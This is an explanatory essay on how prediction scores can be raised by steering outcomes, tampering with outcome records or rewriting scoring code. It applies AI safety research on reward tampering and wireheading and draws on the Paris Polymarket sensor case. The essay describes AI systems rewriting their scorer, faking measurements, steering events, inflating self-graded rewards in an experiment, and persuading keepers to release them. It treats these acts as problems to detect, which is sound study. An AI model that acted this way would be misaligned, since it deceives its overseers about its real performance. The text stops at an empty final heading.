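# Tampering with Outcome Records and Steering Real Outcomes in Prediction Scoring

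## How a prediction is scored and where the score can be influenced

Forecast scoring grades predictions against what later happened. Weather services use it to compare forecasters, companies use it to decide whose sales estimates to trust, and engineers use it to train machine learning systems, many of which learn by making predictions and adjusting according to a score for how far off they were. The score should measure skill at prediction, but a forecaster can also improve it by altering the record of what happened, altering the program that computes the score, or making the predicted event happen. Designers of betting markets and forecasting contracts encountered this problem with human experts. AI safety researchers study it because a capable system that pursues a high score might use the same methods.

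### One forecast, from report to reward

A forecaster, who may be a person or a program, reports this evening a probability of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow at a named weather station. The *outcome* is the fact of whether rain falls on the station that day. A computer can't take in that fact directly, so a gauge collects water, a sensor or an observer reads the gauge, and a database stores a line such as "1.4 mm, rain: yes". That line is the *outcome record*, and it stands in for the outcome in every later step. The *scoring process* consists of the code, people and rules that turn the forecast and the outcome record into a score. An employer might then use the score to decide a bonus, a website to rank its forecasters, or a training algorithm to adjust a program's internal weights so that similar inputs will give a better score next time.

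Any of these links can fail by accident. For example, a spider might build a web in the gauge's funnel, or the code might read the wrong time zone and grade Tuesday's forecast against Wednesday's rain. A good forecast can then get a bad score, because the code scores it using only the record.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a fully automatic version of the chain. Their Oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Suppose the question concerns some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. In the episodes that count towards the Oracle's reward, an automatic system stores the answer o, tracks F through a source that the designers chose beforehand, records a final value f, and gives the reward S(f, o). The reward therefore depends on the recorded value f, not on F itself. Because the system must work out the right answer unaided, the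 designers have to specify the question completely in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke also state that their argument holds only if nothing can manipulate the validation system, a condition that most discussions of scoring leave out.

### Why an honest report earns the best score

The computer scientist John McCarthy posed the design problem in 1956, using the weather as his example. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up: a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he announced and the weather that then occurred, and the first difficulty is to get him to announce the probabilities he actually believes. A payment rule that manages this is a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) defines the idea for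 yes-or-no events in terms of a penalty, whose expected size is smallest exactly when the forecaster announces the true chance. (Some authors call a rule with that "exactly" *strictly* proper, and let a merely proper rule have ties.)

The best-known example is the quadratic or Brier loss. Write f for the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the record shows rain and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is (f − y)², so low is good. Now suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6. A forecaster who reports 0.6 loses 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry, which averages out to 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Other reports do worse:

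| Report | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss when the chance is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Forecasts slightly above or below 0.6 score almost as well as 0.6 itself. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the expected loss into (p − f)² + p(1 − p), where p is the true chance and f is the forecast. The first term is the loss from misreporting, and an error of 0.1 adds only 0.01. The second term is the loss from the weather's unpredictability. It is 0.24 when p is 0.6, peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, and is zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to.

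Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the client sets the penalty to the distance between f and y instead of its square. If the chance of rain is 0.6, the penalty for an honest report averages 0.48, while the penalty for a report of 1.0 averages 0.40. A forecaster trying to minimize the average penalty would report 1.0 whenever the chance of rain was above one half.

All of this arithmetic held p still while f moved. That is reasonable for rain, but it is an assumption, and McCarthy wrote it down. Boeken and colleagues quote the fourth assumption of his 1956 paper, that neither the forecaster nor the paying party "can influence the predicted event", and they observe that most later work on scoring rules also takes the forecast to have no effect on the event. (McCarthy's letter mentions that a colleague, Gleason, found an error in the 1956 paper affecting the case of just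 two possible weathers. The sums above don't depend on it.)

If the forecaster can influence the outcome, the minimum expected loss, p(1 − p), is no longer fixed. A forecaster who could raise the chance of rain from 0.6 to 0.9, and then reported 0.9, would expect a loss of 0.09, while the lowest expected loss at 0.6 is 0.24. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) concludes that strictly proper rules reward honesty when predictions cannot influence the outcome, but in general do not when predictions can.

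There is a second gap even without any influence, because the y in the formula comes from the record. Suppose the gauge misses one rainy day in ten and never records rain on a dry one. A true chance of 0.6 then gives a 0.54 chance of *recorded* rain. A forecaster who knows about the gauge does best to report 0.54, for an expected loss of about 0.248, against 0.252 for reporting 0.6. The rule is still proper, since it encourages an honest probability for whatever the scoring process takes as the outcome, but the client has to make sure that outcome is the actual rain.

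### The chain as a causal influence diagram

Drawing a *causal influence diagram* helps to find every place where a forecaster could affect the score. The diagram is a graph of a decision, its objective and the variables in between. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain the conventions in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Square *decision nodes* stand for what the agent chooses, diamond *utility nodes* for what it tries to maximise, and round *chance nodes* for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision is an information link, showing something the agent knows when it decides.

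For the rain forecast, draw a square for the forecast and a diamond for the score. Four circles hold today's weather, tomorrow's rain, the station's record and the scoring code. The arrows are:

- today's weather → forecast (dotted, since the forecaster has seen it)
- today's weather → rain → record → score
- forecast → score
- scoring code → score

A *directed path* is any route that follows the arrows forwards. The only directed path from the forecast to the score is the single arrow between them. The forecast and the rain still tend to agree because today's weather influences both, but neither causes the other.

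In the same paper, an event is an *instrumental goal* if the agent can cause it and it raises the agent's observed reward. On the graph, influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable sits on a directed path from a decision to a utility node. Rain has a path to the score, but no path leads from the forecast to rain, which is how this graph represents McCarthy's assumption about the event. So making it rain cannot be an instrumental goal for this forecaster, however clever it is.

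Now suppose that a water authority seeds the clouds on any day when the published forecast exceeds 0.9. That adds an arrow from forecast to rain, creating the path forecast → rain → record → score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with a single decision "admits" an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path from the decision to the score runs through that variable. Here "admits" means that some set of probabilities would produce the incentive, though the actual probabilities may not. Seeding might do nothing at this station, or it might only raise the chance of rain from 0.6 to 0.7. In the second case, a forecaster who reports 0.91 to trigger seeding expects a loss of about 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.24 expected from reporting 0.6. This is why Everitt, Hutter and colleagues hold that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal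 but cannot establish one.

The method also separates goals from side effects. If rain forecasts increase umbrella sales, the diagram has an arrow from the forecast to the sales but none from the sales to the score, so the forecaster has no incentive to influence sales. Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply the method to a system that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system can have an incentive to shift opinions, for instance if emotional users click more predictably.

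They acknowledge that the graph doesn't rank incentives by strength, handles causal relations that change over time poorly, and can't be drawn unless somebody already knows where the arrows go. They find it somewhat reassuring that many arrows follow from the designers' own choices. I find this only modestly reassuring for a scoring chain, because the dangerous arrows are mostly ones that no designer put there, such as one created by a database password left in a folder that the forecasting program can read.

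### The forecast and every other action

Influence on the rest of the chain can start from two places, one of which is the forecast itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy it describes, and that this separates social events from natural ones. Grunberg and Modigliani later distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which may have it. A forecast is *performative* if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. For example, when a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers fill it. Publishing a rain forecast probably doesn't change whether it rains, but it could still affect the record, since an observer who has just seen "90% chance of rain" may log a doubtful drizzle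 as rain.

The other starting point is anything else the forecaster can do. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) cites earlier work on experts who can act to change the probabilities of the outcomes after reporting. An employee who has bet that a product will ship late can delay it. A program with network access might send commands, edit files or hire people. Each ability adds arrows from a second decision node into the rain (*outcome steering*) or into the record or the scoring code (*tampering*).

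A forecaster that can influence the outcome only through its published number must use that number both to cause the outcome and to match it, and in the feeble-seeding case these aims conflict. If the forecaster can order the seeding directly, it avoids the conflict. It raises the chance of the outcome to 0.7, truthfully reports 0.7, and expects a loss of 0.21.

Confining a system to answers removes the second means only while the confinement lasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a perfect box and still see a danger, because an Oracle's answers might persuade its keepers to let it out.

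### Aiming at the score, or fitting old data

A path in the diagram is a feature of the forecaster's surroundings. Whether a given system would use it depends on how the system came to produce its outputs.

Engineers could fit a program to ten years of the station's logs by trying different weights, computing the Brier loss on past days, and keeping the weights with the lowest loss. The program's output for a day in 2019 could not change that day's rain, so the procedure would never select weights for their effect on the weather. If the program were then used alongside the cloud-seeding authority, its higher forecasts would cause rain, but the procedure would not have selected the weights for that effect.

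Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write a model's loss after deployment as the sum of its loss on the existing data and the change in loss caused by the model's own effect on the data. Reducing the first part is *learning*, and reducing the second is *steering*. *Performative Power* (2022) makes a similar distinction between ex-ante optimisation, which is supervised learning on historical data, and directly optimising the loss after deployment. Regular retraining is still ex-ante optimisation. Engineers who refit the rain model every month treat the latest logs, which the previous model influenced, as fixed, and they never compare the data that alternative models would have produced.

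*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a behavioural test for telling the two kinds of system apart. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails because it would carry on as before if its heater were rewired to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Most policies from reinforcement learning (training by reward) fail once training has stopped, but the training process that produced them passes.

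The test can be applied to rain forecasts where seeding is strong enough to raise a 0.6 chance of rain to 0.95. A system that picks its reports for their effect on the score will announce 0.95 on such days and expect a loss of about 0.05. If the authority scraps the seeding scheme and the system learns of it, the system will go back to reporting 0.6. The fitted program reports 0.6 before and after. If the operator instead runs twenty slightly different programs at twenty such stations, and each season replaces the worst scorers with copies of the best, programs that happen to exaggerate on seedable days will spread. The operator's whole arrangement then passes the test, although none of the individual programs would.

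*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists selection of this sort as one of several ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though nobody trained it through the effects of its predictions. Its examples of selection are population-based training and economic competition. A model might also search over possible predictions and choose among them by expected score, either by design or because it learned to. Or the behaviour might come from generalisation, when engineers train a model purely on historical data and then deploy it where it knows that it can affect the outcome. These possibilities are theoretical, and the last would be hard to rule out from training scores, because a model that learned to report the probability and a model that learned to get a low loss would give the same answers on historical data.

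## Three ways to gain score, defined and compared in one example

A forecaster might interfere with the rain, the record or the scoring, so each gets its own symbol. Y is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day), R is the outcome record (1 for "rain: yes", 0 for "rain: no") and S(f, R) is the score of a forecast f. In causal inference, do(Y = 1) means that an outside intervention makes it rain, whatever the weather would otherwise have done. P(R = 1 | do(Y = 1)) is the chance that the database shows "yes" on such a day. With a perfect gauge, this chance is 1 and P(R = 1 | do(Y = 0)) is 0.

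- *Outcome steering* changes the probability of Y and leaves P(R | do(Y)) alone. The database still shows rain as rain and dry weather as dry.
- *Record tampering* changes P(R | do(Y)) beyond what the designers intended, for instance so that some dry days go down as wet.
- *Scoring tampering* changes S, the function from forecast and record to score.

Boeken and colleagues write the effect of a published forecast F on the outcome Y as P(Y | do(F)). The matching quantity for steering by any other means is P(Y | do(act)).

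### Holding the event fixed

An act interferes with the record if it would change the record even when the weather is fixed, either as rain or as dry. It interferes with the scoring if it would change the score even when the weather, the forecast and the record are all fixed. The forecast has to be fixed because a different forecast gets a different score in any honest contest. Cloud seeding does neither, because it can only affect whether it rains, which is fixed in every check.

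The test applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's idea of a *controlled direct effect*. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines one variable as having such an effect on another if changing the first changes the second for *some* setting of all the other variables. The word "some" matters because a script that turns "no" into "yes" does nothing on rainy days, so an auditor who tested it only in the rain would clear it. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) notes that there are as many controlled direct effects as there are values at which to hold the intermediate variable. That means two checks for rain and a great many for a share price.

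Work on reinforcement learning includes closely related tests. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent whose actions change the state of the board, which a judge then rewards with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A separate "self-delusion function" determines how the judge's verdict is turned into the reward the agent receives. Normally this function copies the verdict, but if the agent has rigged its sensor, it returns 1 whatever happened on the board. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) draws a similar distinction for an agent that gets reward from observations of a hidden state. It calls an action "task-focused" if the action affects the observation only through the state, and it defines wireheading as exploiting an action that changes the probability of an observation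 even when the state is fixed.

By that definition, seeding the clouds is task-focused. The label suits a chess player or a cleaning robot, whose job is to change the state of something, but a forecaster's job is only to predict the weather. When applied to prediction scoring, the definition therefore puts steering in the same category as honest work, separate from tampering. Whether steering is acceptable needs a separate argument.

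The definition of record tampering also needs the phrase "beyond what the designers intended", because some changes to the record are welcome. Suppose a forecaster cleans out the funnel of the gauge that missed one rainy day in ten. This raises P(R = 1 | do(Y = 1)) from 0.9 to 1 and slightly lowers the forecaster's own best expected loss. It changes the record with the event held fixed, but the client would be grateful for it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues allow for such cases in their definition of input tampering for reward functions, which only covers changes outside the "intended range of variation". For example, a robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but nobody would call that tampering.

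They also warn against holding the wrong variable fixed. If an agent tapes a picture over its camera lens, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state of the world is the same, even though its relation to the feature the designers cared about has changed. Similarly, if the agent points a garden hose into the rain gauge, the gauge still measures the water in its funnel as accurately as before. An auditor who holds "water in the funnel" fixed will find nothing wrong, and has to hold the rain fixed to see that a dry day was recorded as wet.

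### The same forecaster with three different means

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6 every day for 100 days, so about 60 days are wet and 40 are dry. An honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24. Now suppose the forecaster has a lever that turns half of the would-be "no" cases, about 20 of the 40, into "yes", and accounts for it by reporting 0.8.

If the lever seeds the clouds, rain falls on 80 days and the database shows 80 wet days. The forecast loses 0.04 on each of those days and 0.64 on each of the other 20, for an average of 0.16. Scoring the forecast against a diary of the actual weather would also give 0.16.

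If the lever edits the database, 80 days are recorded as wet and the average loss is again 0.16. But rain fell on only 60 of those days. Scored against the actual weather, the forecast has a loss of 0.04 on each of the 60 wet days and 0.64 on each of the 40 dry days. The average is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.24 an honest forecaster gets without a lever.

If the forecaster rewrites the scoring program to always return a loss of zero, the published loss is 0 for a report of 0.6, 0.8 or anything else, so the forecaster no longer has any reason to look at the sky.

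*Recorded accuracy* is how well the forecasts fit the record, and *real accuracy* is how well they fit the outcome. The table lists the corresponding losses separately from the loss that the scoring program publishes, because a rewritten program can publish any number.

| What the forecaster does | Report | Published loss | Loss against the record | Loss against the actual rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
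| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Seeds the clouds | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Edits the record | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Edits the record | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Rewrites the scorer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rewrites the scorer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

A forecaster who edits the database but still reports 0.6 lowers its recorded loss from 0.24 to 0.20, because the record has become more predictable. Its forecasts are still as good as before, but changing the report to 0.8, which lowers the recorded loss by another 0.04, hurts people who use the forecast to plan a harvest. As with the faulty gauge, a proper scoring rule rewards the report that fits the record.

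Rewriting the scorer beats every other strategy in the table, and an honest forecaster can't catch up by becoming more skilled. Africa and Ting prove a general version of this. Suppose a manipulation is available in every state and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while every task-focused action yields at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Then manipulating beats any task-focused action by at least 1 − r, which is 0.24 in the rain example. The proof's assumptions favor manipulation, though, because they leave out any loss from manipulating and any risk that somebody notices and removes the option.

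They also ran a small experiment, training two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment classification, single-digit arithmetic and summarisation. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. On summarisation, with Llama-3.1-8B, reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy (measured by word overlap with a reference summary) stayed near 0.05. In a comparison condition, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from the external measure. Its grades on summarisation still exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. A good part of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control of the reward added the rest. The models did not have to break into anything, because the researchers had given them control of the scoring, but the experiment does show the same pattern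 as the scorer rows in the table, where the published score no longer reflects the quality of the work.

### What an auditor could find

Scoring tampering is the easiest of these to expose if someone has kept the forecasts and the record where the forecaster can't alter them. An auditor runs a clean copy of the scoring program on them and compares the result with the published loss. In the example, the published loss is 0 and the recomputed loss is 0.24 or more.

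An auditor can't tell seeded clouds from an edited database by recomputing the score. In both cases the file contains 100 forecasts of 0.8 and about 80 records of "yes", as it would for an honest forecaster at a wetter station. Another thousand days of data wouldn't help, because the forecasts and records have the same joint probabilities in all three cases.

A second gauge that the forecaster cannot alter distinguishes them. If the forecaster has edited the main database, the two gauges' records differ on about 20 days in 100. An auditor who checks ten days at random has an 11% chance of missing every discrepancy, and checking twenty days lowers that chance to about 1%. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when a patient's treatment affects how doctors measure the result. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes drawing the true value and the measured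 value as separate variables. According to *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, correcting for mismeasurement after data collection requires information that the original data usually lack, such as a subsample in which researchers measured the key variables without error. The second gauge provides this kind of validation subsample.

Adding more gauges is no substitute for keeping a gauge out of the AI system's reach. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where an AI system subverts several measurements together. One of its four datasets consists of short computer programs about a vault that starts out with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and then the program checks the greatest shine and greatest hardness in the vault, and the vault's printed description.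 In one example, the protector puts in a rock as hard as the diamond and overwrites the functions that report the shine and the description. The robber then removes the diamond, but all the measurements still indicate that it is there. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*, where the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

In the harder part of the training data, 40% of the programs are real positives, 10% are fake positives, and 15% are partial failures, in which some measurements are positive and others negative. The researchers built the discrepancies in by hand, so these figures don't measure how often AI systems tamper. An auditor who looks only for disagreement between measurements would catch the partial failures but miss every fake positive. Similarly, comparing two rain gauges that feed the same editable database would miss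 an edit that made both records match.

Even an incorruptible record does not prevent steering. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) analyse a game in which two traders, Alice and Bob, bet on a number that they then determine themselves. The market price starts at 0.5. Alice moves it, and Bob, if he turns up, moves it again. A proper scoring rule pays each trader according to how much their own move improves the price as a forecast, or charges them according to how much it worsens it. Each then casts a public vote of 0 or 1, and the market settles on the average vote. Each trader also holds private information, which an honest vote would reveal.

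Suppose the scoring rule is quadratic and Bob is likely enough to trade. If Alice thinks Bob's information probably points to 1, she moves the price to 0.75 and votes 1. Bob then does best to move the price to 1 and vote 1 too, regardless of his own information. In Brier terms, Alice gains 0.1875 and Bob gains 0.0625. The final price exactly equals the average vote, so the forecast is perfect, and the votes are public, so the outcome is not in doubt. To discover from these results that Bob's vote didn't depend on his information, an auditor would need to know how he would have voted without the market.

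Steering is hard to detect in general because that quantity is missing. In the rain example, it is the 0.6 chance of rain without the forecaster. The same quantity is missing when a forecast's influence makes it less accurate. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads policy makers to impose social distancing, after which infections stay low. The forecast will look wrong even if the case counts are entirely correct. To judge the forecaster fairly, we would have to estimate how many infections the country would have had if nobody had published a forecast.

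One way to get such an estimate is to cut the forecaster off on randomly chosen days, so that it can neither publish nor act, and compare the rain on those days with the rain on the others. The auditor doesn't need to know how the forecaster affects the rain, provided the effects don't carry over from one day to the next. With 100 days of each kind, a difference between 80% and 60% is about 3.2 times its standard error, which is good evidence. With 25 days of each kind, it is only about 1.6 times the standard error and could easily be due to chance. Comparing days when the forecaster chose to act with days when it didn't would be a mistake, because it might prefer to seed clouds that already looked likely to produce rain.

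Many forecasts concern events that happen only once, such as a product launch, so the auditor has no other days to compare. The auditor must instead rely on a model, on similar launches elsewhere, or on direct evidence of interference, such as emails in which the forecaster told the engineers to slow down. Direct evidence can prove that the forecaster interfered without showing how likely a delay was before the interference.

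### Mixed acts, and acts that do neither

Suppose the forecaster seeds the clouds, which turns 20 of the 40 would-be dry days wet, and also runs the script on the database, which changes half of the remaining "no" lines to "yes". The result is 80 wet days and 90 "yes" lines. The forecaster reports 0.9, for a recorded loss of 0.09 and a real loss of 0.17. The real loss is below the honest 0.24, so a client who checked only whether the forecasts had become less accurate would see an improvement and might stop investigating. The second gauge's readings would differ from the database on 10 days.

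Recorded wet days rise from 60 to 90. Tampering accounts for 10 of the 30 extra days if we count the seeding first and 20 if we count the script first, and seeding accounts for the rest. The two splits differ by 10 days, which seeding made wet but the script would have recorded as wet anyway. Statisticians divide an effect like this into *natural* direct and indirect effects by setting the intermediate variable to the value it would have had with or without the act. Both splits are legitimate, because *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* explains that there are two natural direct effects, each of which pairs with an indirect effect to make up the total.

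So a mixed act may have no unique "tampering share", but it still counts as tampering under the test because the script changes the record of a day that stays dry. An auditor can establish that without deciding how to divide the 30 days.

Forecasters can also improve their scores without changing the event, the record or the scoring, for example by choosing which questions to answer. On a forecasting website where half of the questions have a true chance of 0.6 and half have a true chance of 0.95, an honest expert who answers all of them expects an average loss of about 0.144. An equally honest expert who answers only the 0.95 questions expects 0.0475 and will rank far higher. If the website counts an unanswered question as zero loss, forecasters get the best score by answering nothing.

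Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make a similar distinction between tampering and "gaming". In gaming, an agent goes to states where the reward function gives an unintentionally high reward, without altering how states produce observations or how observations produce reward. The forecaster who picks easy questions makes honest forecasts and has a correct record, so its recorded loss matches its real loss. The error is in comparing its average with somebody else's average on harder questions, and an auditor can find this error by reading the list of questions.

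Withholding a forecast can also be a form of steering. If the water authority seeds the clouds only after a forecast above 0.9, a forecaster that withholds its forecast may keep the day dry. This might raise its score if it has already answered a related question about tomorrow's river level.

### Armstrong's narrow measurement channel

*Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) examines the same boundary using the term *wireheading*, which AI researcher Stuart Armstrong treats as the AI counterpart of artificially stimulating a human brain in place of genuine experience. He concludes that wireheading exists only relative to an intended goal. In his example, an AI gets its reward when a human tester presses a button, and it tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the AI's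 builders want him to press the button and go away, the same software, behaving in the same way, is doing what they want. Record tampering also depends on the intended goal, as in the example of the cleaned rain gauge.

His follow-up post, *Defining AI wireheading*, uses the example of an AI whose task is to raise the air pressure. Armstrong counts it as wireheading if the AI rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who decide its reward, sets every barometer to read high, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. The AI could instead raise the pressure by filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which he calls a failure of alignment but not wireheading. By his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that is meant to measure the goal but no longer does after the manipulation.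 "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured.

Armstrong discusses tests like the one that holds the event fixed, in which wireheading means changing a measured value without changing what it measures. He accepts these tests within their limits, but objects that somebody has to specify the channel in advance, and an agent may find a channel that isn't in anybody's diagram. That is a fair criticism, since whoever draws the diagram for the rain station may well leave out the garden hose. His own definition covers more cases but is somewhat vague. He points out that the domes could grow and merge until a single dome covered the planet, which would no longer be wireheading, so there must be unclear cases in between. A reader of the post replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That may be right in practice, but it doesn't settle how to classify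 a medium-sized dome if somebody builds one.

The two approaches mostly agree about the rain station. Editing the database and rewriting the scorer are wireheading by Armstrong's definition, and seeding the clouds over a whole county resembles the carbon dioxide case. Picking easy questions resembles his example of a school that teaches to the test. He also excludes that from wireheading, except in extreme cases, because teachers would drill pupils in specific skills anyway.

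The two definitions can classify the same act differently when the event is small. Suppose a client asks for the probability that a particular office lamp will be on at noon, and the forecaster walks over and switches it on. With the lamp's state held fixed, this act changes neither the record nor the scoring, so it is steering. Under Armstrong's definition, the classification depends on what the client wanted. If the client wanted a forecast that matched the lamp, the forecaster delivered one. If the client wanted to find out how well the forecaster predicts, the lamp was a narrow channel for measuring that skill, and it stopped working as a measure once the forecaster touched the switch. On that reading, steering is a kind of wireheading in which the event is the measuring instrument.

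## Hard cases: when the record settles what counts as the outcome

Whether switching on the lamp counted as tampering depended on what the client wanted to learn. Prediction markets raise the same problem with real money. On Polymarket, a betting platform, users trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The price works as a forecast, so 60 cents means traders put the chance at about 60%. Each market has a written rule naming the source Polymarket will use to decide who gets paid.

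### The Paris thermometer

In early April 2026, Polymarket settled its markets on the daily highest temperature in Paris using an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport owned by Météo-France, the national weather service. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that temperatures there averaged 18°C on the afternoon of 6 April. That evening the reading rose by about 4°C in twelve minutes, peaked at 22.5°C according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), and fell back.

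It happened again on 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station's temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell slowly to 16.9°C, then jumped to 21.9°C in twelve minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time. A heater near the sensor would have that effect, because warming the same air by 5°C cuts its relative humidity by about a quarter. A gust of warm, dry air might also do this, but no neighbouring station showed the rise, which is better evidence for a heater than the drop in humidity.

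One trader made more than $21,000 on 15 April by betting that 18°C would not be the day's high. The stake was $119, according to Michigan Public (2026). Ta Nea cites the blockchain analysts Bubblemaps for a return of 180 times on shares bought shortly before the spike, which is consistent with a payout of about $21,400 on $119. At those odds a share cost roughly half a cent, so other traders considered it almost certain that the high would be 18°C. For 6 April, reported winnings range from $14,000 in the report by Kennedy and colleagues to almost €30,000 in Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*. The contracts for the two days drew about $1.4 million in bets combined, and each had more than double the usual volume.

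The readings and the payouts are established, and interference with the sensor is strongly suspected. DL News reported that Météo-France's technicians inspected the station and that the service then filed a complaint with the airport police, citing "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". Almost anyone could have reached the sensor. Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) describes a one-metre barrier beside a public road, with no camera pointing at it. Two meteorologists concluded that someone had probably interfered, and one of them suggested a heating device. The popular theory that someone used a hair dryer is unverified. The public knows the 15 April bettor only by the username "xX25Xx", and a well-timed long shot doesn't prove that the bettor went near the airport.

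The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the national office for combating cybercrime. That date comes from *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), in which ANJ, France's gambling regulator, explained why it had ordered internet providers on 16 July to block Polymarket. More than two months into the investigation, ANJ wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked", while the Straits Times' *France blocks access to betting site Polymarket* states the hacking as fact. Polymarket responded to the block by saying it was in dialogue with the prosecutor's cybercrime unit.

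### Literal and intended questions

The market's title was about Paris, but its rule for 6 April defined the answer as the "highest temperature recorded at the Charles de Gaulle Airport Station", taken from the website Wunderground. Struct reproduces the rule on its market-tracking site.

Suppose that someone did heat the sensor. If the question was how warm Paris would get, the outcome Y is the air temperature over the city, and the station's reading is part of the record R. The heater changes the record even with the air temperature over the city held fixed, so heating the sensor is record tampering. But if the question was what the station would record, Y is the reading itself. The heater changes Y, and the website still copies Y faithfully, so P(R | do(Y)) is unchanged. By the same definitions, heating the sensor is now outcome steering, and anyone who forecast 22°C was right.

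The heater does the same thing in both descriptions, but they differ in which link of the chain they call the outcome. The Paris chain has several candidates: air over the city → air at the sensor → thermometer reading → table on the website → payout. An act is steering if it changes the chosen link or anything before it, and tampering if it breaks the connection after that link.

| What the question is about | Heating the sensor | Editing the website's table |
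|---|---|---|
| How warm Paris gets | Record tampering | Record tampering |
| What the thermometer reads | Steering | Record tampering |
| What the website's table shows | Steering | Steering |

The table could have another row for the question "What will Polymarket pay?" Breaking into the payout code would then be steering too. Nobody would commission such a forecast, but the example shows that the definitions can't classify an act as tampering or steering until somebody has chosen the outcome.

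Real accuracy also depends on whether the forecast is scored on the literal question or the intended one. Suppose that on the evening of 15 April a forecaster gave a 99% chance that 18°C would stand as the day's high. The Brier loss is about 0.98 on the literal question, close to the worst possible, but 0.0001 on the intended question if 18°C would have stood without the heater.

Designers have a good reason to write literal rules. Armstrong and O'Rourke's automatic scoring needs a question completely specified in advance, and "the temperature of Paris" isn't, because the city has many temperatures at once. Naming a station, a website and a unit removes the ambiguity. It also moves the literal question closer to the record, so more kinds of interference count under the rules as steering the outcome rather than tampering with the record.

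On 19 April, Polymarket switched from the Charles de Gaulle station to the one at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. Struct's *Will the highest temperature in Paris be 18°C on April 22?* has nearly the same rule as before but names the new station. The platform and its customers evidently regarded the station as a replaceable way of finding out about Paris, since the switch would have changed the subject of the question if they had cared about the Charles de Gaulle reading for its own sake. Yet the rule in Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7?* settles on the highest figure in a "Daily Observations" table, which is one step further removed from the weather itself, although the title is still about Paris.

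The platform did not refund anyone for the April contracts, although Mealha points out that it had suspended settlement of other bets when the circumstances were unclear. By letting the payouts stand and changing the station, it in effect used the literal question for old contracts and the intended one for new ones. That might be defensible for payments, since traders need to know when a payment is final, but it would be a poor way to judge forecasters. Anyone ranking forecasters on their April results should leave out the two evenings or rescore them using readings from neighbouring stations.

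### The Myrnohrad map

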